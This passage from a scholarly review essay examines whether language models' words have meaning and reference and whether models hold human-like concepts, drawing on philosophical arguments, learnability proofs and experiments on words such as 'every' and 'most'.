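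They make a different objection to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who proposed in 2021 that a name used by an AI system refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with that name. If most of the text about people named Muhammad concerns a famous boxer, the proposal implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to a theory that assigns one source to each string of letters, but it has less force if the source can vary with the context, as the numbers inside the network do.

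### Words without intentions

In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green shares Koch's conclusion but objects to the claim that models apply words in the same way as the texts they learned from. A person may call a beach ball red because she sees it, which a model without perception cannot do. Koch could reply that only the reference needs to stay the same, and that a blind person's "red" refers to the same colour as everyone else's. Green's other objection, that Koch's argument covers only names and words for kinds of things, is harder to answer. Nobody pointed at something and named it "most", so even if a chain connects a model's "blue" to blue things, this doesn't give "Most of the dots are blue" a truth condition.

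Green bases a more general argument on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, the act of producing words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Green can perform a phatic act by saying "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, as long as he is sensitive to the fact that it is a Swahili sentence made up of a noun and a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and it can still be true. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of that sentence would not form words, because grammar would have had no influence on the shape. Green argues that language models are sensitive to grammar, so they perform phatic acts and their words have the usual meanings.

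There is good evidence that language models are sensitive to grammar. Millière and Buckner describe tests, which models generally pass, where a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. In one experiment, researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and its subject-verb agreement got worse, so the model had been using that information. It is less clear whether sensitivity to grammar is enough for meaning. Green says that phatic acts by definition use words with their standard meanings, but a sceptic can then deny that a model's output meets the whole definition. To answer the sceptic, we need a reason to think that the meaning of people's words doesn't depend on their intentions either.

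Stone and Stojnić look for this reason in human mistakes. Suppose someone wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but a slip of the tongue produces "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Her statement is false and would lose her a point in a quiz, even though she never intended to use the word "rats". In another case, a doctor points at a room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours," not knowing that his patient has swapped rooms with someone else. The nurse who treats the new occupant can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

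According to Stone and Stojnić, the word a speaker produces depends on which item is selected from her mental vocabulary, and its meaning depends on that item's history. For example, "racket" is two words with the same spelling. One goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the other began as a Middle English imitation of a noise. A language model also acquires items from people's use of them, and its training separates the "racket" found near "tennis" from the one found near "din". Stone and Stojnić conclude that the model's output consists of real words with their ordinary meanings. They compare the model to a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

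This account gives the same verdict on Sita as Hattangadi and Schoubye do. Her vocabulary selected the word for the animal, so her sentence is false. The slip about rats is a better test, because the selected word doesn't match the speaker's intention. If a word meant whatever concept caused it, the speaker's "rats" would mean cats and her sentence would be true. Hattangadi and Schoubye can avoid this result by appealing to convention, which they agree limits what a speaker can mean. But convention then gives the sentence a meaning the speaker did not intend, which is what Stone and Stojnić need.

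Words that depend on context are a harder case. The chatbot's reply about the dots has a truth condition only if something determines which dots it is about. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language settle what such words refer to by making some candidates more prominent than others. As evidence, they give the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this odd because they hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, who occupies the matching position in the first half. If listeners simply looked for the most plausible intention, they would choose Thatcher.

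A rule of this kind works well for the puzzle book because the user has just mentioned one set of dots. Even Hattangadi and Schoubye allow for output that relies on the user's prompt in this way. But if a model produces "Malik is quite tall" with nothing before it, no rule seems to supply a comparison class. Green suggests that, for many purposes, readers can supply what is missing. Some of a model's sentences may therefore have complete truth conditions while others have only partial ones, as is also true of sentences that people write on scraps of paper and leave for strangers to find.

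### Naming something new

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend a view on which a model's words have only borrowed meaning, like the words on a photocopy. A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if the page fell into the copier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald then raise the problem that a chain of earlier uses can't explain the reference of a name that nobody has used before.

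Language models also produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, so the comparison with a photocopier does not fully fit them. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word is a copy and keeps its meaning. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the whole string meaningless, because only luck put the words in that order. They then consider a program that replaces the names in a given sentence with other names. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. They suggest that language models similarly preserve intelligibility. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

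Hattangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistics as English texts. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and produce the same output as one trained on English, so they infer that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. But the texts in this example are intelligible to the community that wrote them. The example changes what the words mean, and externalists already accept that two systems can be the same inside while their words refer to different things, as on Twin Earth.

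New names are a more serious problem for borrowed meaning. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody in the training text had called him that. In a second example, a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Nobody could have named the parts before the model drew the picture. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to manage this task but report no test of it.

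They consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the missing reference.

- The people who gave feedback in post-training might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without such training could do the task too.
- The developers might, just as the makers of a thermometer intend its readings to indicate temperatures that nobody has yet thought of. But another team might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its output would seem equally meaningful.
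- The user who wrote the prompt might, but a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- The readers might. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, though readers can equally find meaning in a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand.

Another answer is that the model itself intended the name to refer. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it, and assuming that it is rational, explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that an intention to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre explains the model's output simply and predicts how it would answer further questions. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should take novel reference as some evidence that models have intentions. One could also deny that the new names refer to anything, but this would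 mean treating apparently meaningful text as meaningless.

Stone and Stojnić answer that a new name doesn't need an intention behind it, even when a person invents it. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and produces the same description of Marion Starlight, but who is thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and has mixed up the facts. They hold that his text is still about Robespierre. This judgement is less secure than the one about rats. Lucy referred to Peano although her only belief about him was false, so one could equally say that the friend referred to Barras and got the facts wrong.

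Their answer works better for the picture. In their version, the friend draws a cockerel and a frog and writes, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker." He meant the names the other way round, but readers will use "Ted" for the cockerel. The word "rooster" already has a meaning and the drawing contains only one rooster, so the sentence gives "Ted" a reference without relying on the friend's intentions. If a model's ordinary words have their ordinary meanings, the same explanation can apply to names it introduces for things in a picture it has just drawn. Novel reference then gives no separate reason to think that models have intentions, though it doesn't show that they lack them.

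### Truth conditions, knowledge and content

The claim that a model's output has truth conditions is easily confused with the claims that the model knows those truth conditions and that its internal states have content. A photocopier can produce a true sentence about Shakespeare, but it doesn't know what the sentence means, and nothing inside it represents Shakespeare. When Green recites his Swahili sentence, he has many mental states with content, but he doesn't know the sentence's truth condition. An infant who estimates the number of dots in a picture has an internal state that represents a quantity, but produces no sentence. Knowing a truth condition presumably requires internal states with content, but no other inference between the three claims is safe.

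The arguments about models support different claims. The octopus story is mainly about knowledge, and Harnad asked about the symbols inside a system. Koch, Green, and Stone and Stojnić defend only the claim about output. Lederman and Mahowald complain that Mandelkern and Linzen often switch, without saying so, between asking whether a written word refers and asking whether the agent who produced it refers. Some apparent disagreements in this debate are therefore not real, since one can accept that the octopus sends true messages and still deny that it understands them.

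Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classifies positions in the debate by whether they attribute semantics to language models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both. The positions also differ over whether the semantics is inferential (consisting in relations to other expressions) or referential. Those who accept referential semantics disagree about whether its causes lie inside or outside the system. Søgaard counts 16 possible combinations and finds that people have defended only five. He prefers a sixth, on which both kinds of system have inferential and referential semantics, and the referential semantics has causes both inside and outside the system. Because he asks whether these systems exhibit semantic understanding, his classification is more about what they know than about what their sentences mean.

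### What text can fix

If a model's sentences get their truth conditions from the history of their words, the model could produce true sentences without having learned anything about those conditions. How much a model could learn about them from text is a separate question, which William Merrill and colleagues have studied mathematically.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) considers a learner that sees only text but can find out from it whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. In computer code, for example, a programmer may assert that two expressions are equal. The learner must label each expression so that two expressions get the same label exactly when they mean the same thing. This is possible if every expression keeps its value in all contexts. The learner goes through all expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one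 that equals the given expression as its label. But if values can change with context, two expressions may agree in every context the learner has checked and differ in the next. Merrill and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do the task for some such languages. Natural languages have many words and phrases whose reference changes with context, such as "she" and "the dots", though real text also contains clues other than assertions of equality.

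A year later, in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Linzen reached a more positive result by making assumptions about the people who write the text. They assumed that writers say only what is true, and that they weigh the information a sentence gives the reader against the effort of producing it. They also assumed an ideal model, which has learned the exact probabilities of the text such writers produce. Then a sentence x entails a sentence y if and only if

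P(x, y) / P(x, end) = P(y, y) / P(y, end)

Here P(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and P(x, end) is the probability that it consists of x alone. Each side of the equation therefore gives the odds that a writer adds y instead of stopping.

The two sides match when x entails y. For example, if x is "Most of the dots are dark blue" and y is "Most of the dots are blue", adding y after x tells the reader nothing new, so the odds of adding it depend only on the effort of writing it. The same is true of writing y twice. If writers repeat y once for every 50 times they stop after it, they should also add y after x once for every 50 times they stop there. If x doesn't entail y, writers are more likely to add y when it is true, because it gives new information, but truthful writers will not add it when it is false. The first effect raises the odds of adding y and the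 second lowers them, so the proof also depends on their not cancelling out.

Real writers repeat themselves much more than the theory's ideal writers do. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill and colleagues applied a similar test to trained language models, using existing sets of sentence pairs. The models' probabilities predicted entailment well above chance, though not perfectly. But entailed sentences were relatively likely to follow, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers suggest this is because people often restate or explain what they have said, as in "Most of the dots are dark blue, so most of them are blue." The result is good evidence that a model's probabilities carry information about entailment, but it is also evidence against the theory's account of how that information gets into text.

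Even perfect knowledge of entailment would not determine truth conditions. If we swap the meanings of "blue" and "yellow", "Most of the dots are dark blue" still entails "Most of the dots are blue", but both sentences are now about yellow dots. A learner who knew only which sentences entail which could not tell the two interpretations apart. An externalist can say that the history of the word "blue" determines which interpretation is correct for the model's output, but the model has not learned this history.

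### Learning "every"

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, argue that models cannot fully learn even the entailments. Their main example is "Every object is blue". They describe possible situations with lists such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is blue, a₃ is not blue", and ask whether a model could learn to pick out exactly the lists, of any length, that fit the sentence. Their proof concerns infinitely long lists because, for a fixed number of objects, "every" can be replaced by statements joined by "and".

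If a model is trained on lists of up to n objects, its evidence fits both "every object is blue" and "the first n objects are blue". Asher and colleagues assume that before training the model gives equal weight to all hypotheses. The next m objects have 2ᵐ possible patterns of blue and not blue, and training gives the model no reason to prefer the all-blue one. They conclude that the model cannot learn "every", and that each model has a maximum list length beyond which it fails. They extend the argument to many other words, including "most", "always" and "if".

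This proof depends mainly on the assumption of equal weights. A child who gave equal weight to every hypothesis could not learn "every" from a finite number of examples either. Trained networks do not seem to weight hypotheses equally. Millière and Buckner report that models trained only on sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs correctly applied the rule of agreement when many words separated the subject from the verb.

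Asher and colleagues have a second proof that doesn't need equal weights. A model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so a list becomes less probable as it gets longer. On their definition, a model has learned "every" only if the probability of each fitting list stays above some fixed threshold, and the probability of a long enough list will fall below it. But the probability of a list is different from the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether everything on it is blue. The second probability could stay high however long the list is, so the proof does not rule out a model that always answers correctly.

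BERT-large, a language model from 2018, answered correctly for all five short descriptions in which everything had the colour in question and wrongly for all five in which something did not. A program that always answered "yes" would have had the same score. RoBERTa-large, a similar model, got all nine uniform lists right, but only 4 of the 53 lists with an exception, and none of those with five or more objects. GPT-3.5 and an early version of ChatGPT did better, but their answers changed from day to day, and they sometimes answered that everything was blue when the list didn't specify one object's colour.

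These models are several generations old, so their errors with ten objects are weak evidence about the systems people use in 2026. The proofs apply to models of any size, provided their assumptions about how a model learns hold. Millière and Buckner note that proofs about what a network can compute may also stop applying when developers change its architecture or the way it produces an answer. A model that writes out its reasoning, for instance, could check the 31 dots one at a time and keep a count. If it still made mistakes with "every" or "most", that would be evidence about what it knows, but its sentences could have truth conditions anyway, just as Green's Swahili sentence is about a dog whether or not he could pick one out.

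## Whether a language model has human-like concepts

On a mentalist account, a language model means what people mean by "cat" only if the word leads to something inside the model that resembles a person's concept of a cat. Tracing the word's history is not enough to show that it does. A model trained only on text has no perceptual records of cats, so it is most likely to meet this requirement under the theory that identifies meanings with roles in thought.

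### Learning a role from text

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that text-trained models probably have some meanings of this kind already. They first deny that reference determines meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such accordions exist, and "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one. A country might issue stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill think we would recognise these as stamps because, roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The meaning of "stamp" thus depends on how the concept relates to payment, letters and delivery.

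These examples show that a word's meaning isn't the collection of things it actually applies to. They are less of a problem for Lewis, whose intensions cover possible stamps. But Piantadosi and Hill want to explain how a thinker recognises a glass stamp, and a function from possible cases to sets of stamps doesn't explain that.

If meaning consists of relations among internal states, researchers have to examine those states to find out what a model means, because its architecture, training data and training objective can't tell them. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn the right relations from text because people's concepts produced the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which gravity produced. They also cite a mathematical finding that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with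 many dimensions. Text might similarly preserve some of the structure of human thought, even though it is a limited record of that thought.

These comparisons show only that the structure could be recoverable. Of the two imaginary speakers, Alex learned "most" as a comparison of numbers and Bob learned it as pairing, but they always agree about which sentences with "most" are true. A model that learned only which of those sentences they accept would have no evidence about how either of them represents the word.

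Piantadosi and Hill accept that the question is empirical. In some work they cite, researchers translated between languages by lining up the lists of numbers that models had learned for each language's words, without being told which words matched. This can work only if words have similar relations to one another in both languages. Another study found that a model trained on text had recovered important parts of the geometry of colour (which colours are close to which). Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have fully human concepts. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they expect perception and action to make a model's concepts richer.

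### What people do with words

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, also hold that words point to concepts, but they want to know what those concepts let people do. Suppose Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog. Her friend understands that dogs need feeding and letting out, although she mentions neither. Lake and Murphy list five things that a representation of word meaning has to support:

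- describing a scene, or understanding a description of it, as in "That knife is in the wrong place"
- choosing words to suit a goal, such as asking for a knife to cut the butter
- following instructions, such as "Pick up the knife carefully"
- making and understanding new combinations, such as "apartment dog"
- changing one's beliefs because of what someone says, for example on hearing that dolphins are mammals

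In 2020, Lake and Murphy judged that text-trained models fell short on all five tasks. Many chatbots now accept pictures and operate other software, so these tasks no longer separate them from people as clearly. However, Lake and Murphy required a model to have representations that would let it describe the world if someone connected the right equipment, so it did not need a camera or hands of its own.

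They also argued that linking a system to perception doesn't by itself give it concepts. They took an image-recognition network that correctly identified ordinary umbrellas and tested it on photographs of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers. Of the network's 1,000 labels, "umbrella" had a median rank of 181 for these pictures and a best rank of 42. An image-captioning system also called a chest of drawers a piece of luggage. Both systems had learned what umbrellas or suitcases usually look like, but apparently not what they are for. The two systems are old, but their errors still support the argument.

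Block's requirement is stricter in one respect, because he includes a concept's links to perception and decision in its role. In a text-only model, a state for cats can respond only to tokens and affect only which tokens the model outputs, so it has at most part of the role Block describes. Fodor's example of Helen Keller makes it hard to say which connections are essential, but Keller could feel water and drink it, and a text-only model has no connection of this kind.

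### The structures between words and the world

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, argue from the mentalist side that models lack what people use to refer. (This is the linguist Elliot Murphy, not Lake's co-author, the psychologist Gregory Murphy.) They are replying to *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), in which Mandelkern and Linzen argued that a model's "Peano" refers to Peano because of the name's history. Baggio and Murphy object that this works at best for names and natural-kind words. In their view, the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to concepts, not to a thing that someone once named. Interpreting "here" requires knowing where the speaker is, and a language model doesn't seem to be anywhere in the relevant sense.

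Baggio and Murphy hold that a speaker's mental states determine how even a name refers, although things outside her head may partly determine what it refers to. They conclude that neither models nor their words refer, because models lack the mental structures that connect language with the world. They still want to be able to call a chatbot's biography of Peano false, so they suggest that it can be about him in the sense that it has the same subject matter as a person's biography of him would.

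This compromise is unstable. "Peano taught in Bologna" is false because of facts about the actual Peano. If being about Peano is enough to make those facts relevant, aboutness connects the sentence to him much as reference would. If it isn't enough, Baggio and Murphy have not explained how the chatbot's sentence can be false. Their claim about missing structures also needs more evidence. They point out that GPT-4 divides "motionlessness" into the tokens "motion" and "lessness", which are not the units linguists recognise, but this, like Hattangadi and Schoubye's point about "bat", concerns only the input.

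Arai and Tsugawa avoid the question of mental structures by adopting the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism. Like Block, Brandom explains meaning by inference, but he focuses on the inferences that a community's norms support rather than on what a state in someone's head tends to cause. Someone who asserts that Felix is a cat is committed to Felix being an animal, even if she doesn't think of it. Arai and Tsugawa argue that this suits language models, which process words through their relations to other words and learn from human feedback which answers people accept. They propose that truth for a model is a matter of consensus, and see it as an advantage that nobody has to decide whether the model has intentions.

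The proposal makes it easier to say that a model's sentences have meaning, but it doesn't show that the model has concepts. A dog that has learned not to bark at guests does what the household's rule requires without grasping the rule. Post-training may give a language model more than this, but rewarding some answers over others doesn't show that it does. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge a tension between Brandom's theory and networks that compute with numbers instead of sentences. For a mentalist, two systems could obey the same norms and have different concepts, so she still needs evidence about what is inside the model.

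### Four tests from psychology

Psychologists have several ways to study concepts without asking anyone whether a sentence is true. Each needs a substitute measure in a model.

| Test | What it measures in people | What replaces it in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | How alike two things seem | The angle between two lists of numbers |
| Typicality | How good an example or property seems | Closeness to the category's name, or the probability of a continuation |
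| Feature norms | What people think a thing looks, feels or sounds like | Ratings or properties the model produces when prompted |
| Priming | How much a related word speeds up a response or makes it likelier | How much a related word raises the next word's probability |

For similarity, researchers usually compute the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

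The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lake and Murphy used it to find the words closest to "dog". An older method based on which words appear together gave "barked", "wagging" and "leash", which are related to dogs but not similar to them. BERT gave "dogs" (0.67), "cat" (0.44) and "horse" (0.42). It also placed "pig" and "bulldog" equally close to "dog" (both 0.37), which few people would do.

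BERT could also use context. In "She swims toward the bank", its numbers for "bank" were closer to those for "shore" (0.74) than to those for "ATM" (0.51). In "She deposits it at the bank", the order was reversed, with 0.51 for "shore" and 0.66 for "ATM". Lake and Murphy accept this as evidence that BERT could partly tell the senses apart, but point out that moving towards the right sense is easier than representing what a riverbank is.

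Cosines are also harder to interpret than similarity ratings. Plisiecki (2026) warns in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that each layer of a network mixes meaning with grammar and surface form, so a researcher has to justify her choice of layer. How common a word is, whether it is capitalized and how the model splits it into tokens can all affect the cosine. Two words may have a high cosine partly because both are rare. A high cosine is good evidence of similar meaning only after a researcher has ruled out such causes.

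Typicality is how well something fits a category. In 1973, Lance Rips and two colleagues built a map of animals from people's similarity ratings. The distance between "bear" and "mammal" on the map helped predict how quickly people could verify that all bears are mammals. Plisiecki suggests that similarity in a model should follow people's typicality ratings most closely for everyday categories such as "chair", and less closely for broader ones such as "furniture" or narrower ones such as "kitchen chair". Checking for this pattern would test whether the model organises categories as people do, not just whether it can identify their members.

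People also judge how typical a property is of a combination of words. In a 1988 study, Gregory Murphy found that people considered losing money more typical of empty stores than of stores or of empty things. They seem to work this out from what they know about stores and customers. Lake and Murphy tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on 15 combinations. For example, they checked whether it gave "lose money" a higher probability after "Empty stores" than after four alternatives, such as "Regular stores" and "Crowded stores". It passed for 7 of the 15, while random choice would pass for 3 on average. Two of its successes may have come from repeated words, as in "Green bicycles are painted green". It also treated rust as more typical of new saws than of ancient ones.

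Priming is the hardest of these tests to interpret. People recognise a word faster after a related one, but a network performs the same sequence of computations for each token, so researchers have to measure probabilities instead of response times. They can also check whether cosines between word vectors predict the size of people's priming effects. In 2017, the psychologist Paweł Mandera and colleagues made this comparison using a large database and concluded that models of this type can explain semantic priming.

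Lake and Murphy object that priming partly reflects which words and things occur together. In an analysis of earlier studies, similarity alone produced about half as much priming as association did. "Cat" may prime "bowl", but no one could learn what a cat is from this association. The problem is worse when researchers measure priming by the model's own probabilities. If "bowl" often appears soon after "cat" in the training text, training directly pushes the model to give "bowl" a higher probability there, so priming in a model may show only that training worked.

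### Word clusters in RoBERTa

Researchers can also look for human distinctions in the numbers a model assigns to a word before it processes any context. The word "bat" gets the same numbers whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. These numbers might be placeholders, with all the information about meaning coming from later layers. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) tested this idea on RoBERTa-base, a small model trained to fill in missing words.

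RoBERTa's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, each with a list of 768 numbers. Grindrod and Grindrod used a standard algorithm to sort the tokens into 200 clusters of similar lists. They set aside 74 clusters that consisted of symbols, parts of words or a few forms of one word. Among the rest, they identified 67 clear examples of clusters whose words had related meanings. One contained animals, another contained words for smells, and a third contained words such as "horrible" and "disgusting".

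Grindrod and Grindrod then compared the clusters with people's ratings of words. For example, they divided ratings of valence, or how pleasant a word is, into eight bands. Of the 340 rated words in the cluster with "horrible", 270 were in the three least pleasant bands, compared with about 63 expected in a random selection of the same size. To decide whether a cluster was unusual, they calculated the probability of its counts in all eight bands and compared it with the probabilities for 100,000 random selections.

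| Property that people rated | Unusual clusters, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Concreteness (how perceptible the thing is) | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 36 |
| Valence | 27 |
| Iconicity (whether the word's form resembles its meaning) | 9 |
| Taboo | 6 |

Seventy-three clusters were unusual for at least one property. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the threshold was below 1 in 20,000 and there were only 1,000 comparisons. Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the taboo clusters and one of the age clusters because they had too few rated words. They also warn that a cluster may reflect another property that tends to accompany the rated one. For example, medical terms formed an unusual cluster for taboo, but taboo isn't what unites them. The iconicity results might reflect the number of syllables.

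The study is good evidence against the placeholder hypothesis. The concreteness result is the most interesting for a mentalist, because people's ratings of concreteness depend on what they can perceive, and RoBERTa had perceived nothing. But distinguishing "bicycle" from "justice" in this way requires much less than a concept of a bicycle. Grindrod and Grindrod also didn't change the numbers to see how the model's output changed, so the study shows what information is available to later layers but not how they use it.

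### Rating a word and listing its properties

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares two ways of testing the same concepts in 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In the first test, the models rated 751 English nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as colour, taste and smell, emotion and morality. Each item had the form "I relate this word to …". Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89.

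In the second test, Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models a task that people had done in an earlier study, which was to list whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the properties into four categories: sensory and motor experience, internal states and emotions, social life, and verbal associations. For each category, they tested whether the models often gave such properties for the same nouns as people did. The best model's correlation with people averaged about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Larger models were not reliably better.

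The result has a few possible explanations besides a difference in concepts.

- The people in the original study responded to German nouns, while the models received English translations. But in another experiment, with 236 abstract words and no mention of translation, the best models reached only about 0.33, against 0.91 for people.
- Another language model did the sorting, which might have introduced errors. When people sorted the answers of three leading models again, the average correlation changed by only 0.014.
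- The figure of 0.97 compares groups of people, whose individual quirks average out, whereas each model resembles one respondent asked ten times. Some of the gap may come from this. Yet the models agreed with one another much more than with people, so their answers follow a shared pattern and are not just noisy.

The three leading models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned fewer emotions and internal states. This shared pattern may come partly from post-training. A chatbot that has learned to give helpful explanations might list near-synonyms for "justice" where a person would recall feeling cheated. Comparing each chatbot with its base model would test this explanation.

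Chlapanis and colleagues also examined Google's Gemma models internally using sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break an activation down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features tracked people's ratings on dimensions such as the social one. When the researchers strengthened these features, the models listed more properties of the matching category. The models therefore have information about these dimensions that can affect what they write, but they don't seem to use it as people do when listing properties freely.

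### Matching ratings without the experience

A model can learn to match people's ratings because people have written down what they experience. Someone blind from birth can likewise learn from others that lemons are yellow. She has a concept of lemons and can correctly state their colour, but she doesn't rely on a memory of how they look. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes models as exploiting the results of human experience in their training text without having had the experience. Researchers also publish their ratings, so some models may have encountered the answers they were supposed to produce.

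If models get their concepts from text, they should do worse where text records less of the experience, and there is some evidence that they do. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models could learn about emotion from language alone but had "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge". Chlapanis and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues found something similar in 2025, when models' ratings matched two large sets of human ratings less well on the senses and movement but well on other dimensions. However, another team compared nine models in 2025 and found gaps for emotion and social life too.

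In the lists of properties, however, the leading models produced roughly as many sensory and motor properties as people did, though often for different words. They fell short most clearly on emotions and internal states. A model may rate "grief" as an emotional word but not usually list emotions among its properties. Studies that use only ratings would miss this difference.

*Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) offers a stricter standard for comparing systems, on which a system implements a theory of meaning if its objects, structures and processes correspond to those in the theory. Matching people's ratings shows at most that the outputs correspond. Grindrod thinks models can still provide "how-possibly" explanations, which show one way an ability could arise without showing how it arises in people. For example, a text-only model that matched human ratings of colour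 words would show that a system can produce those ratings without experience of colour, but not that people produce them without using theirs.

Comparisons with the brain don't solve the problem either. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which language models predicted brain activity better than other models of meaning. But Plisiecki points out that people also process grammar and the form of words when they read, so a model could predict the activity partly by tracking these.

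### Whether the right relations are enough

A conceptual role theorist can reply that this demands too much. If a concept is its role, it doesn't matter whether the role came from experience or from reading. Someone who learned "and" from a logic textbook has the same concept as someone who learned it at home, provided she makes the same inferences. On this view, a model with the right relations among its states has the concept and isn't merely imitating it.

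This is a good reply to the complaint that models learned from text. But the relations still have to be right, and some of the evidence against models concerns the relations themselves. Lake and Murphy tested how BERT classified 31 animals in both singular and plural sentences. It classified "squirrels" as "mammals" but "a squirrel" as a "bird", and its singular and plural answers disagreed for 51.6 per cent of the animals. GPT-2's answers disagreed for 35.5 per cent. These conflicts reveal a fault without any comparison between the model and real squirrels. The failures are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026, but the test is fair on the role theorist's own terms.

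The lists of properties are a more recent test of the same kind. If "justice" tends to lead people to memories and feelings but leads models to related words, the concept's role differs between them. The role theorist could answer that what comes to mind first is incidental to a concept's role. But then she can't cite priming as evidence that models have human-like roles, since priming also concerns what a word brings to mind. A better answer is Block's view that meanings can be more or less similar. The ratings suggest considerable similarity and the lists suggest much less, so no single percentage would describe how human-like the concept is.

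How much of a concept a text-only model lacks also depends on the word. A model that consistently made the right inferences with "and" would have everything the theory requires for that concept. "Postage stamp" depends largely on relations to other concepts, which text describes well, though people also recognise stamps and stick them on letters. The connection to sight is a large part of the role of "red", and a text-only model can have at most the rest. People use "most" in inferences that text can spell out, but they also apply it to dots they see for a fifth of a second.

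## Whether the "most" experiments can be run on trained networks

Two teams adapted the dot experiments for neural networks in 2018 and 2019. Their networks were small and learned only this kind of task, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. But they followed the human experiments more closely than later work on quantifiers has, and they ran into problems that anyone repeating the experiments on a language model would also face.

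### Networks trained on shapes and dots

Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, tested FiLM, a network that takes a picture and a sentence and answers "true" or "false". They trained it on about 100,000 computer-generated pictures, each with five captions and up to 15 coloured shapes. One version was trained only on captions with "more than half" or "less than half". The other was trained on many kinds of caption, such as "Exactly two squares are yellow", and only about 8 per cent of a sample of these contained "half". The varied captions included "at most", but neither version was trained on "most" as in "most of the shapes". By the end of training, the two versions classified 99.4 and 98.9 per cent of captions correctly.

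The test pictures were harder. Each had two kinds of object in a ratio between 1:2 and 7:8, and the objects were scattered at random, arranged in pairs or separated into two sides. At 1:2, both versions were right at least 99 per cent of the time in every arrangement. At 7:8, the version trained on varied captions scored 85 per cent on random pictures, 82 on paired ones and 72 on separated ones. The other version scored 87, 79 and 80. Arranging the objects in pairs didn't help either version, which counts against the idea that they judge "most" by pairing objects off, as the same result did for people.

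Accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got closer, even in pictures with 17 to 21 objects, more than any training picture contained. Kuhnle and Copestake concluded that the network had developed something like an approximate number system. The ratio it could tell apart 75 per cent of the time, which they called the "Weber fraction", was about 1.11 for random and paired pictures and 1.16 for separated ones, close to the 1.14 often reported for adults. In the accuracy formula for direct comparison, these ratios correspond to a w of about .11 for random and paired pictures, .15 for separated ones and .14 for adults. But people who judge "most" on scattered dots have a fitted w of about .3, so the network resembled people comparing two numbers more than people judging "most".

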